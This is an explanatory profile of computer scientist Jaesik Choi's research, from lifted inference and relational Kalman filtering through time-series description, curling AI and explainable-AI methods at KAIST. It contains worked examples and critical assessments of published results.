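# Jaesik Choi's Career in Explainable AI, from Illinois to KAIST and INEEJI

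## Training at Illinois and Berkeley: probabilistic reasoning about groups of similar objects

Jaesik Choi is a South Korean computer scientist who works on explaining what AI systems do and on forecasting from large sets of measurements. As of December 2026, he is a professor at the Graduate School of AI at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, where he holds an endowed chair and directs the Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center. He is also chief executive of INEEJI, an industrial AI company he founded in 2019.

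Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that show people why an AI system gave a particular output or how it works inside. For example, a method might mark the sensor readings that influenced a forecast of furnace temperature, or find the units in a neural network that respond to a given concept.

Before working on explainable AI, Choi studied how to compute probabilities for large numbers of similar objects without treating each one separately. The dates below come from his English *Curriculum Vitae*, and most are supported only by his own documents.

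| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| August 2004 | BS in computer engineering, Seoul National University |
| May 2012 | PhD in computer science, University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign |
| May 2012 to January 2013 | Postdoctoral research associate, Illinois |
| January to July 2013 | Postdoctoral fellow, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory |
| July 2013 to August 2019 | Assistant, then (from September 2017) associate professor, Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) |
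| July 2017 to present | Director, Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center |
| January 2019 to present | Chief executive, INEEJI |
| September 2019 to present | Associate, then (from September 2024) full professor, KAIST |

The Berkeley fellowship lasted only half a year, but Choi kept an affiliation with the laboratory after he left for UNIST. He dates the end of the affiliation to October 2018 in his English CV, October 2019 in his Korean CV, and August 2019 on the homepage where he posts news. The difference matters little because the joint papers in his publication list had all appeared by 2018.

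### The thesis: computing with groups

At Illinois, Choi first worked with his adviser, Eyal Amir, on planning the movements of robot arms. The university's Beckman Institute gave him its Cognitive Science/Artificial Intelligence Award in 2009. In his doctoral thesis, *Lifted Inference for Relational Hybrid Models*, Choi (2012) studied large probability models. A relational model describes how kinds of objects, such as banks and markets, affect one another without listing every bank. A hybrid model mixes continuous quantities with discrete ones, such as yes or no. Lifted inference computes probabilities for a group of interchangeable objects at once instead of one at a time.

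A hundred yes/no variables, such as whether each of a hundred borrowers defaults, have 2^100 joint states, about 1.3 × 10^30. If the borrowers are interchangeable, meaning that swapping any two leaves every probability unchanged, then the probability of a joint state depends only on the number of defaults, which can take 101 values, from 0 to 100. A program can find one weight for each count k, multiply it by the number of ways to choose k borrowers out of a hundred, and add up the 101 terms.

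For continuous variables, the saving is in the covariance matrix. A joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution over 100 variables needs a 100-by-100 table of how much each variable varies and how each pair varies together. Because the table is symmetric, specifying it takes 100 variances and 4,950 covariances, or 5,050 numbers. Interchangeable variables share one variance and one covariance, so two numbers specify the whole table. The inverse of such a matrix, which many Gaussian calculations require, also has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Inverting an arbitrary n-by-n matrix by the usual methods takes on the order of n³ steps, but a short formula gives both values of this inverse.

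The hard part is preserving the pattern during the computation. In *Lifted Inference for Relational Continuous Models* (2010), Choi, Amir and Hill used a model of a recession to work this out. In the model, the state of the economy affects market sectors, and the sectors affect banks' revenues. Finding the probability density of the recession variable requires integrating over all the other variables, including each bank's revenue. Integrating out one bank's revenue ties together all the sectors that the bank dealt with. In general, the result is a single function of every sector, so the compact description is lost.

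Gaussian terms that link pairs of variables keep that form when a variable is integrated out. Let R be a bank's revenue and M₁ to Mₘ the changes in m market sectors, and let a term exp(−(Mᵢ − R)²/2σ²) link the bank to each sector. Integrating over R leaves, up to a constant, a product over all pairs of sectors of exp(−(Mᵢ − Mⱼ)²/2mσ²), so the next step can start from the same form. Every bank in the group yields the same integral, so the program can compute it once and raise the result to the power of the number of banks. In the general case, computation time grows linearly with the number of variables and with the square of the number of groups, while the ordinary calculation's time grows with the cube of the number of variables.

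For the test, they enlarged the model from 2 to 2,048 banks or market sectors and stopped any run after an hour. The ordinary method did not finish with 512 banks or with 512 sectors. A version with only the first of the two new elimination steps handled 2,048 banks but failed at 1,024 sectors. The full method handled 2,048 sectors in about 151 seconds. Choi and colleagues noted that the only terms they had found that keep the pairwise form were variants of the Gaussian, and that the algorithm could not handle discrete variables. Choi worked on a third problem for the next five years. Each observation of a single bank sets that bank apart from the others, so with enough separate observations no groups remain.

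### Filtering when every object has its own data

The problem is worst for quantities that change over time, because new observations keep coming. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts a quantity's next value, then corrects the prediction when a noisy measurement arrives. When the filter tracks many quantities together, each round requires inverting a matrix, and the computing time for this grows with the cube of the matrix's size.

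Choi, Guzman-Rivera and Amir used a housing market as their example in *Lifted Relational Kalman Filtering* (2011). The houses start out alike, but when one sells for $370,000 and another for $500,000, earlier lifted methods would put them in separate groups. The paper's method avoids this split because the variance of the filter's corrected estimate doesn't depend on the sale price. If the filter's estimate of a house's value has mean μ and variance v, and a sale price o has noise of variance w, then the corrected mean is (wμ + vo)/(v + w) and the corrected variance is vw/(v + w).

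Suppose the filter estimates both houses at $400,000 with a standard deviation of $100,000, and sale prices have noise with a standard deviation of $50,000. After the two sales, the estimates are $376,000 and $480,000, but both have a standard deviation of about $45,000. The paper proves that covariances behave the same way. A program can therefore store a separate mean for each house and one shared set of variances and covariances for the group, without splitting the group even if every house sells at a different price.

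In a simulated market of up to 1,000 houses, followed over 50 time steps, the lifted filter's running time rose linearly with the number of houses, while the ordinary filter's rose cubically. The experiment used random parameters and measured only speed. In his thesis abstract, Choi claimed that the method scales the exact Kalman filter from 1,000 variables to 1,000,000,000. This is believable for problems in which the variables fall into a few groups and stay there. A full covariance matrix for a billion variables would have about 5 × 10^17 distinct entries, but a billion means fit on an ordinary disk. At the same 2011 conference, Ahmadi, Kersting and Sanner presented another lifted approach to the filter in *Multi-Evidence Lifted Message Passing, with Application to PageRank and the Kalman Filter*.

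The rest of the thesis dealt with the discrete part of hybrid models. *Lifted Relational Variational Inference* (Choi and Amir, 2012) approximated large models by mixtures of independent, identical yes/no variables. For the hundred borrowers, this means assuming that they all default independently at the same rate, though that rate is uncertain.

The 2011 filter keeps a group intact only if every member receives the same number of measurements. For example, if one house sells and its neighbor does not, the house that sold has a smaller variance afterwards, and the group splits. Choi and colleagues wrote that they saw no general remedy except to regroup the variables approximately.

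### Groundwater

That remedy came out of work on groundwater with Albert Valocchi, a civil and environmental engineer at Illinois, and Tianfang Xu. Wells pose this difficulty because water levels across a region rise and fall together, but nobody measures every well every month. In *Learning Relational Kalman Filtering*, Choi, Amir and colleagues (2015) split a group when its wells had different measurement histories and merged the pieces later. Merging works because the wells' variances converge. If two wells go k time steps without a direct reading, while at least one reading elsewhere in the group informs the estimates at every step, the gap between their variances is at most proportional to c^k, for a constant c below 1. After a few steps (four in the experiments), the program can average the variances and treat the wells as interchangeable again, with a bounded error.

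The paper also gave a way to learn the model's parameters from data, which the earlier work had assumed were known. For a single group, the best-fitting noise parameters are one mean, one variance and one covariance, each averaged over all members. A program can therefore estimate the full matrix and average within its blocks.

The test on real data used wells in the Republican River basin, which covers parts of Colorado, Kansas and Nebraska. The dataset contained monthly water levels from more than 3,000 wells over 850 months, but many wells had few readings, so the team kept only the 1,182 with at least 45. The wells had no group labels, so a clustering algorithm formed the groups. On 10,038 held-out measurements, the grouped filter had an average error of 4.36, compared with 5.10 for the ordinary Kalman filter, a reduction of about 15 percent. It also assigned higher probability to the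 actual readings.

The improvement in accuracy is more interesting than the timings, because grouping wells that are only roughly alike discards information and could be expected to reduce accuracy. Accuracy probably improved because 45 readings from one well provide little information about its parameters, and pooling them with readings from similar wells makes the estimates more stable. However, the result comes from one basin and a comparison with one baseline, and the paper's other accuracy test used synthetic data generated from a grouped model, which favors a grouped method.

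Others have continued this work. *Lifted Hybrid Variational Inference*, a 2020 paper, presents approximate methods for mixed models. The methods exploit near-symmetries even with a large amount of continuous evidence. Choi returned to the subject in two co-written chapters of *An Introduction to Lifted Probabilistic Inference* (MIT Press, 2021). He wrote the one on hybrid relational models with Kristian Kersting and Yuqiao Chen, and the one on directed models with co-authors including David Poole, who had sat on his thesis committee.

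### Berkeley: electricity prices, compressed data and household demand

At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Choi joined the Computational Research Division, where his main collaborators were Kesheng Wu and Alex Sim. He now studied long streams of numbers instead of banks and wells, but his work still consisted largely of finding structure in a covariance matrix or a data set that greatly reduces the computation needed.

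In *Fast Change Point Detection for Electricity Market Analysis*, Gu, Choi and colleagues (2013) looked for the moments when hourly prices began to behave differently during the California electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. At every hour, their method assigns a probability to each possible length of time since the last change. To score each possibility, it fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, to the corresponding stretch of prices and checks how well the fit predicts the next price. A series of n prices has n(n + 1)/2 such stretches, and each fit takes on the order of n³ steps, so the total is on the order of n⁵. But for prices along a single time axis and a common choice of covariance function, the covariance matrix has a special form that lets a recursion produce all n predictions for a given hour in about n steps, which reduces the total to the order of n².

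The new program ran at least ten times faster than the old one on 1,000 prices. It could process more than 10,000 prices overnight on a laptop, while the old one failed to finish 10,000 in 24 hours.

The program's findings are less certain. One detected change fell on July 1, 2000, the day California's grid operator cut its price cap from $750 to $500 per megawatt-hour. Other matches are loose. The team paired a change on February 11, 2001 with blackouts in mid-January and Enron emails from late February. The crisis had so many events that almost any date would fall near one. Gu and colleagues called the matches anecdotal and asked for systematic tests, although their abstract describes the method as effective at detecting signals that precede major events.

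Choi's work with Sim on shrinking data before storage is directly linked to his thesis. The invention is listed on the homepage in May 2015 as "Data Reduction Method with Locally Exchangeable Measures", where "exchangeable" is the statistical term for interchangeable. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Data Reduction for Streaming Data*, explain that most blocks of a typical data stream have similar probability distributions and that much of the fluctuation within them does not matter to the scientist. They cut storage more than a hundredfold by treating statistically similar blocks as equivalent, and still preserved the prominent features of the stream. The method loses the exact original values, so it is unsuitable when the small fluctuations are themselves the signal. Choi and Sim are the inventors on the US patent, *Data reduction methods, systems, and devices* (2019), which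 was filed in November 2014 and granted in July 2019. The Regents of the University of California own it.

The third project sought to estimate how much electricity households would have used if their utility had not introduced higher late-afternoon prices. This baseline is needed to work out how much the new prices saved. Taehoon Kim, an undergraduate in Choi's group at UNIST, spent the summer of 2014 as an intern at Berkeley. *Extracting Baseline Electricity Usage Using Gradient Tree Boosting* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2015) won the best paper award at that year's DataCom conference, according to Choi's homepage and CVs.

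In *Predicting Baseline for Analysis of Electricity Pricing*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2016) used hourly electricity readings from three summers, the first under the old flat price. The readings came from about 1,600 households in each of three groups: a control group, a group that had to opt in to the new prices, and a group that could opt out. Gradient tree boosting, which combines many small decision trees, predicted hourly use with an error of about 0.84, less than half that of linear regression. Its most useful inputs were the household's consumption a day and a week earlier. Those figures do not exist for a baseline that has to run for years, so the program had to use its own predictions instead. Errors accumulated, and predicted demand rose gradually over the month.

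So the team replaced the prize-winning method with a simpler one. On summer days averaging above 65°F, the part of a day's consumption that varies with the hour rose almost linearly with the average temperature, with correlations above 0.9. To predict a day's consumption, the new method finds the day in the first summer with the closest temperature and rescales its hourly pattern. The opt-in households used about 11 percent less electricity than this baseline in peak hours in the first year of the new prices and about 13 percent less in the second.

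The control group makes the second figure harder to interpret. These households paid no peak surcharge, yet in the second year their peak use was nearly 6 percent below the prediction. Kim and colleagues suggest that they had heard about the other households' behavior and copied it. An error in the baseline would explain the shortfall equally well, and it would also account for part of the saving credited to the opt-in group.

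## UNIST: software that describes time series in words

UNIST, in the industrial port city of Ulsan, promoted Choi to associate professor in 2017 and named him a Rising Star Distinguished Professor in September 2018, a title he kept until he left for KAIST. During his six years at UNIST, he took charge of the XAI Center and began research for the steelmaker POSCO. Much of his group's work there concerned time series, or sequences of measurements over time.

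An early grant from Korea's National Research Foundation funded Choi from December 2014 to November 2017 to develop fault-diagnosis algorithms for current and next-generation nuclear systems. He worked on them with R. Vilim and Y-S Park of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Chicago. His homepage lists the grant as 600 million won, but his CV lists 523 million. No title in his publication list mentions nuclear systems, so it is hard to tell what the project produced.

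### From kernels to sentences

The group's best-known work on time series is a program that writes a description of several series at once. It extends the Automatic Statistician, which other researchers had built for single series. In *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014) showed how a program could choose a Gaussian process to model a data set and then describe the model in English.

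A Gaussian process needs a kernel, a function that gives the covariance between the values at any two times. The Automatic Statistician starts from five simple kernels:

- white noise, for unrelated jitter
- constant, for a fixed level
- linear, for a straight-line trend
- squared exponential, for smooth curves
- periodic, for repeating patterns

Adding two kernels gives the kernel for the sum of two independent curves, such as a rising line plus a yearly cycle. Multiplying a periodic kernel by a linear one gives a cycle whose swings grow over time. A third operation switches from one kernel to another at a certain date, and a fourth applies a kernel only within a window of dates.

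The search begins with white noise alone. The program tries every permitted one-step change, such as adding a smooth or linear kernel, and fits each candidate's parameters to the data. It then keeps the best candidate and repeats the process from there, up to a preset number of rounds.

A more complicated kernel nearly always fits better, so the program scores each kernel with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes complexity. The BIC is −2 log L + p log n, where L is the probability density that the fitted model assigns to the data, p is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of data points. The program chooses the kernel with the lowest score.

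Suppose a series has 100 points. A three-parameter kernel reaches a log-likelihood (log L) of −120 and a five-parameter kernel reaches −115. Their scores are 240 + 3 × 4.605 = 253.8 and 230 + 5 × 4.605 = 253.0, so the larger kernel narrowly wins with the lower score. With 100 points, each extra parameter has to raise log L by about 2.3 to be worth including, and the two extra parameters together raised it by 5, slightly more than the required 4.6.

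The program writes the report by multiplying out any brackets, which leaves a sum of products, and describing each product separately. A later paper from Choi's group includes a component described as "periodic with a period of 1.4 years but with varying amplitude". The period comes from the periodic kernel. The next sentence, "The amplitude of the function increases linearly away from Apr 2017", comes from a linear kernel, whose spread is zero at one date and grows in proportion to the distance from it.

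### One description for several series

A single series often contains too little evidence for a useful description. When the program analyzed General Electric's 2001 share price alone, it fitted the fall after the September 11 attacks with a rapidly varying smooth curve, treating it as ordinary drift. In *Automatic Construction of Nonparametric Relational Regression Models for Multiple Time Series*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Hwang, Tong and Choi (2016) had the program analyze several series together. Yunseong Hwang wrote his master's thesis on the system and then joined the internet company NAVER. Anh Tong later became Choi's first PhD graduate. Choi calls this version the Relational Automatic Statistician.

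The preprint, *The Automatic Statistician* (2015), describes two versions. The simpler one fits a single kernel to all the series and gives each series only two parameters of its own, to shift and stretch the scale. The program adds up the log-likelihoods of all the series and searches as before. This saves parameters in much the same way as Choi's earlier models of interchangeable objects. For six stocks, separate kernels needed 49 parameters and the shared kernel needed 18, and the reported BIC fell from 2,220 to 2,066. The formula gives about 2,134 for 18 parameters, not 2,066, but that is still lower, and therefore better, than the BIC for separate kernels. With several stocks to compare, the program also isolated the drop and recovery after September 11 as a separate component confined to a window of dates.

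A single shared kernel is too rigid when the series differ, so the other version adds an individual kernel for each series. Searching for these kernels step by step would take far too long, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of series. Hwang and colleagues instead gave every series a spectral mixture kernel, a flexible sum of fading waves that can approximate many other kernels.

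They tested both versions on three kinds of data:

- daily prices of up to nine large US stocks from May to December 2001
- monthly house price indexes for up to six US cities from 2004 to 2013
- daily dollar exchange rates of four emerging-market currencies in the second half of 2015

The models then forecast the next 13 or 14 values. The table shows the root mean square error, a measure of the typical size of the forecast error, for the largest set of each kind.

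| Data | Separate kernels | One shared kernel | Shared plus individual kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 stocks | 8.35 | 9.77 | 4.85 |
| 6 cities' house prices | 7.96 | 5.33 | 3.10 |
| 4 currencies | 330.00 | 282.24 | 201.56 |

The version with individual kernels beat separate kernels on all seven sets. The fully shared kernel, which is easier to describe in words, forecast worse than separate kernels on all three sets of stocks. The currency errors come mostly from the Indonesian rupiah, which traded at well over 10,000 to the dollar while the other three currencies traded below 100.

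The spectral mixture improved accuracy but undermined the program's original purpose, because it has no simple description in words. One ICML reviewer raised this objection and noted that the results had no error bars. Another asked for samples of the generated text and wondered what a banker would make of "CW(SE + CW(WN + SE, WN), CONST)", the kernel the program found for the currencies. This kernel picks out a window from mid-September to mid-October 2015, when markets were reacting to news about US interest rates and China's foreign reserves. The original program, run on each currency separately, found a change only in the rupiah.

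### Choosing what to share

The group's next system dropped the spectral mixtures. *Discovering Latent Covariance Structures for Multiple Time Series* (Tong and Choi, 2017; ICML 2019) gives the program a pool of kernels that can be described in words and lets each series use any subset of them. A table of yes/no entries records which series uses which kernel. The table's prior is an Indian buffet process, named after diners who take popular dishes and try a few new ones. This prior allows an unlimited pool but gives higher probability to tables in which the series use only a few kernels.

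With K kernels in the pool, each series has 2^K possible subsets, so checking them all quickly becomes impractical as K grows. The program temporarily replaces each yes or no in the table with a number between 0 and 1, which lets it improve the table gradually from random samples. It also expands one kernel in the pool at a time and undoes the change if the BIC does not improve.

Tong and Choi trained the models on the first 90 percent of each series and tested them on the rest. The new model had lower errors than the 2016 one on stocks (4.58 against 4.88), on currencies (133 against 208) and on a new set of gold, oil, the Nasdaq index and a dollar index (0.76 against 0.97). It did worse on house prices (4.37 against 3.17), which is understandable if the six cities did follow one pattern, since a model that assumes a common pattern has less to learn. The paper's error bars come from five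 runs on each data set, so they show how much the fitting procedure varies but give little indication of how the model would do in another period.

The paper also includes part of a generated report. According to the report, all four series in the new set share the 1.4-year cycle, gold, oil and the dollar index share a smooth component that varies over about 2.7 weeks, and the Nasdaq has its own linear trend. The sentences are easy to read, but their precision is misleading. The data cover three years, which is only about two 1.4-year cycles. The report also gives the shape of that cycle a typical scale of 4.9 days, although the data are weekly.

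### What the sentences explain

Hwang and colleagues overstate their method when they describe it as finding "common, shared causes of changes". A shared kernel means only that two series vary in the same manner, for example smoothly over a few weeks. Once the kernel is fixed, the model treats the series as independent, so a rise in one gives no information about the other. In a demonstration, Tong and Choi's program correctly assigned two curves to one kernel. They had drawn the curves separately from the same periodic kernel, so neither curve had influenced the other and no event had affected both.

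A kernel does not record direction either. In these models, a curve and its upside-down mirror image are equally probable, so oil and the dollar can share a component while one rises and the other falls. Tong and Choi saw such opposite movements in the plotted curves that accompany the text, not in the text itself. Similarly, the 2016 program found a window of dates in the stock prices, but people who knew what had happened in September 2001 had to supply the cause.

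The sentences do, however, describe the model unusually faithfully, because the program builds it from parts that already have names and can translate it directly into words. A neural network consists of many unnamed numerical weights, so anyone explaining one of its decisions has to work out afterwards which inputs or internal units mattered. Choi's group was by then also building neural networks, including one that played curling.

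### Curling

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) developed a program for simulated curling. Kyowoon Lee and Sol-A Kim were students in Choi's group, and their co-authors were Choi and Seong-Whan Lee, a professor at Korea University. In curling, two teams take turns sliding stones across ice toward a target. Each team throws eight stones in a round, or "end", and only the team with the stone nearest the center scores.

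Programs for Go choose among at most 361 points, but a curling shot can go anywhere, and a slight change in aim can decide the end (a round of play). A program that considers only shots on a coarse grid misses good ones, while a fine grid makes the search too slow. The team's neural network uses a grid of 32 by 32 cells and two directions of spin, but only to suggest where the search should start. The network also estimates the probability of each possible score for the end, from −8 to 8.

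The search then tries shots in the simulator. It estimates each shot's value from the results of that shot and similar ones, giving more weight to closer shots and to those it has tried more often. Suppose shot A has averaged 0.6 over 10 tries and a nearby shot B has averaged 0.4 over 30, and each try of B counts half as much as a try of A because of the distance between them. The estimate for A is (10 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 30 × 0.4)/(10 + 0.5 × 30) = 0.48. Using results from nearby shots makes sense in curling because the simulator adds random error to every throw, so a stone aimed at A may well end up like B.

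The program next picks a shot that has a high estimate or that it has explored little. It samples new shots near that one and adds the sample whose surroundings it has tried least. The network rates the resulting position, and the program updates its averages. After many repetitions, the program plays the shot it has tried most, counting trials of nearby shots.

The network first learned from the shots of the program that had won the 2016 tournament. Lee and colleagues put the number at 0.4 million, while Kim gives 4 million in her master's thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-End Games* (2020). The network then learned from 5 million shots of play against itself, which took a week on five graphics processors. To measure the effect of the search over similar shots, the team tested programs with and without it against the same opponent, the program without the search as it was before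 self-play. Over the course of self-play, the winning rate rose from 53.2 to 66.0 percent with the search, but only from 50.0 to 54.2 percent without it. The search therefore helped mainly by making the program's own games more useful for training.

A full match also requires planning across ends, because the team that scores throws first in the next end and loses the advantage of the last stone. Kim's thesis includes a table of winning chances compiled from the recorded games. A team throwing first in the final end wins only 35.5 percent of the time with a one-point lead and 72.5 percent with a two-point lead. The program uses this table to choose shots that raise its chance of winning the match.

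With the table added, the program played 200 games against each of five earlier tournament programs and won between 55.5 and 86.3 percent, depending on the opponent. The 55.5 percent was against the strongest opponent and has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unclear from those games which of the two was better.

The group won two competitions in Japan, one at the Game Playing Workshop on November 10, 2017, and the other at the University of Electro-Communications (UEC) annual digital curling tournament in March 2018, against five Japanese teams. According to UNIST, the program tied for first in the UEC tournament with seven wins and three losses, then won two playoff games.

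The work was part of a larger project, led by Korea University, to build a curling robot called Curly. Korea University's *Smarter than AlphaGo, Curly's first competition with humans* (2018) credits the November win to CurlBrain, the project's strategy software, without naming Choi's group. Scientific American's *Watch a Robot AI Beat World-Class Curling Competitors* reports that Curly later won three of four games against top-ranked South Korean teams.

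Lee and colleagues emphasized that their network needed no hand-crafted features, but programs that draw on human expertise have remained competitive in digital curling. UEC (2025) lists the winner of a 2025 tournament, which used a newer simulator. The winning program took 15 of its 16 games with scoring rules that partly encode what its developer learned from Canadian coaches.

Kim also writes in her thesis that the curling model is hard for people to interact with because it is a black box, a weakness the time-series programs did not have. She proposes explaining the shot the search chose by studying the ones it considered and rejected.

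## The XAI Center and KAIST: explaining what neural networks do

The XAI Center's main concern is the black-box problem. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT set up the center at UNIST in July 2017, and it moved with Choi to KAIST in 2019. In *Welcome to XAIC*, Choi writes that the center aims to develop machine learning methods that let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The wording closely follows the stated goal of an earlier program at DARPA, the US military's research agency. David Gunning, who ran that program, was lead author of *XAI—Explainable artificial intelligence*, a short overview he published with Choi and four others in Science Robotics in December 2019. The paper won a 2025 Frontiers of Science Award from the International Congress of Basic Science.

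The ministry has given the center two grants, 15.4 billion won for July 2017 to December 2021 and 13 billion won for April 2022 to December 2026. Choi's homepage lists no later grant. In his 2025 keynote, *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Choi said the government had invested a total of 45 billion won in explainable AI, a figure that probably includes other projects. By his count, the first grant produced 87 papers at leading AI conferences and 11 industrial projects in fields such as steel, semiconductors, intensive care and credit rating.

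The center also teaches. In December 2025, KAIST held five days of tutorials in Seongnam and online for researchers, students and people in industry (KAIST, 2025). Two of the days covered mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a language model produce its behavior.

Choi became an associate member of the National Academy of Engineering of Korea in January 2025, and KAIST gave him his endowed chair that March. His first two PhD graduates are now assistant professors, Anh Tong at Korea University and Haedong Jeong at Sogang University. Jeong worked on two of the explanation methods described below.

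### Dividing credit among inputs

Input attribution estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixels and the result is a heatmap.

One simple approach uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. This fails when the output has leveled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for the output.

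Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. The credit for each input is its change from the baseline times its average gradient along the way. The credits add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

For f = x₁ × x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 3), the attributions depend on the path between the two points. Along the straight line, the gradient for x₁ is the value of x₂, which averages 1.5, so x₁ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is the value of x₁, which averages 1, so x₂ gets 3 × 1 = 3. If x₁ changes first instead, the product stays at 0 while x₁ rises, because x₂ is still 0, and then climbs to 6 as x₂ rises, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 6. The attributions add up to 6 on both paths, but the split between x₁ and x₂ is very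 different.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with identical roles and values. Averaging over several paths can also meet this condition, but the results may differ. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the straight line gives all the credit to the first number. Averaging over the two orders in which the numbers can change gives each half the credit. The authors concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

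Choi's group chose to average attributions over multiple paths. *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution* (Jeon, Jeong and Choi, 2023) starts from the fact that many neural networks divide the input space into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. An attribution computed along one path reflects only the regions that path crosses, which are very few of the vast number in an image network.

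The method draws random paths by "stick-breaking". For each pixel, the program breaks a random piece off a stick of length 1, then a random piece off the remainder, and so on. The length of each piece is the fraction of the distance from the baseline that the pixel covers in one jump, and the program picks a random moment for each jump. The pixel's final credit is its average over many such paths.

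A single setting controls the size of the pieces. With very small pieces, every path is close to the straight line, and the method reproduces integrated gradients. With one piece per stick, each pixel jumps to its final value at a random moment, so the pixels change one by one in random order. In the example of the smaller number, changing the setting therefore moves the result between the two answers above. The user still has to make a subjective choice, but it is now about how to sample paths instead of which path to take.

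Jeon and colleagues tested the method on three image networks and 50,000 photographs. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores its pixels in order of credit, so a good heatmap should quickly raise the network's confidence. The new method scored between 0.44 and 0.70, against 0.10 to 0.24 for integrated gradients. The deletion test removes the pixels with the most credit first, so lower scores are better. The new method scored 0.018 to 0.051, against 0.036 to 0.066 for integrated gradients.

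The insertion result is limited evidence for the new method, because FullGrad, an older method, also did well at insertion (0.42 to 0.56) but did worse than integrated gradients at deletion. The insertion test may favor smooth heatmaps that restore whole patches of an image at once. A third test gives stronger evidence. The team removed the 10 percent of pixels with the most credit from a set of small images and trained a new network on what remained. The network's accuracy was 31.0 percent when the pixels were removed using the new method and 39.7 percent when they were removed using integrated gradients, so the new method's pixels carried more information.

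A 2025 paper by Wonjoon Chang, Myeongjin Lee and Choi, which Choi presented in his keynote, deals with inputs that duplicate each other. Suppose either of two inputs alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and both together also give 1. The Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs can be added, gives each input a credit of one half. The group's method ignores the negative interaction between the inputs and gives each a credit of 1. This keeps redundant evidence from looking weak, and in the group's tests fewer inputs were enough to recover the original decision. But the credits now add up to 2 for an output of 1, so they are no longer shares of the output.

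Other researchers have since varied the starting point of the path. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) presents a method that averages over baselines along the straight line. With evenly spread baselines, each input in the product example gets 2 instead of 3. The total is 4, which is the final output (6) minus the average output along the line (2). In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), the path runs through probability distributions instead of single inputs. Integrated gradients is still the most widely used path method, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

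### Repairing an image generator

Heatmaps don't show which parts of a network produced its output. In 2021 Choi's group looked for the internal units that cause image generators to produce flawed images, and tried to correct those units without retraining the network.

In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) examined images of faces, churches and bedrooms made by generative neural networks. They found visible flaws, such as transparent walls or hair that merged into the background, in 17 percent of the churches, 39 percent of the faces and 41 percent of the bedrooms.

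They labeled 2,000 images as normal or flawed and trained a classifier to tell them apart. A heatmap method then marked the areas of each flawed image that had influenced the classifier. They compared these areas with the areas where each unit in the generator was most active. A unit's "defective score" is the overlap between the two divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the flawed images.

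Switching off the 20 highest-scoring units in one layer removed some flaws but missed others, because many units can contribute to the same flaw. Switching off more units damaged the good parts of the image. The final method therefore weakens units gradually over the first several layers. It selects the highest-scoring 20 percent of units in each layer and multiplies each unit's activity by 0.9 × (1 − s), where s is its score rescaled to between 0 and 1. A unit with a rescaled score of 0.8 keeps 18 percent of its activity, and one with 0.3 keeps 63 percent.

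The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of images differs statistically from real photographs (lower is better). The last column shows how many of 500 corrected images human raters labeled normal.

| Images | Flawed | Corrected | Normal | Rated normal after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 46.95 | 23.96 | 22.37 | 54.5% |
| Faces | 36.16 | 34.71 | 29.80 | 53.0% |
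| Bedrooms | 61.17 | 40.71 | 29.15 | 46.8% |

Raters also saw some improvement in 86 to 96 percent of the images. But the method sometimes removed a flaw by simplifying the picture, such as by deleting glasses from faces or changing the structure of a church. Tousi and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned to associate glasses with flaws. If so, an error in the explanation led the program to remove something that belonged in the image. The gains were small on two newer generators, where the distance fell from 117.9 to 113.1 and from 145.2 to 143.9.

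The group has since applied the idea to speech. In 2025 Kyowoon Lee and colleagues changed the pitch and duration of synthetic speech by editing a model's internal activity, again without retraining it.

### Circuits in image classifiers

The 2021 method scores units one at a time, but a network usually spreads a concept over many units. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) look for circuits, which are connected units in successive layers that together represent a concept. Dahee Kwon and Sehyun Lee, both PhD students at KAIST, were joint first authors.

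For a given image, the program starts from units that respond to it more strongly than to about 99 percent of other images. It then uses two scores to decide which units in the next layer to connect to each of these units.

- **Neuron sensitivity** measures how much a unit in the next layer depends on the first. The program silences the first unit and records how far activity falls in each unit of the next layer. If three units fall by 6, 3 and 1, their scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
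- **Semantic flow** measures whether two units respond to the same things. If 4 of the 10 images that most activate the first unit are also among the top 10 for the second, the score is 0.4.

The program connects two units if the first score is unusually high and the second is above the layer's average. It then repeats the process from each new unit until it finds no more connections. In a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits, including three that the researchers labeled sky, flags and a clock. The program does not name the concepts, so people infer them from the images that activate each unit most.

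The team tested the circuits by silencing the units in them and measuring the change in the network's output score for 100 images. In ResNet50, a widely used network, the average score fell from 17.2 to 6.4. Silencing the same number of units outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.1, and silencing random units lowered it to 15.7.

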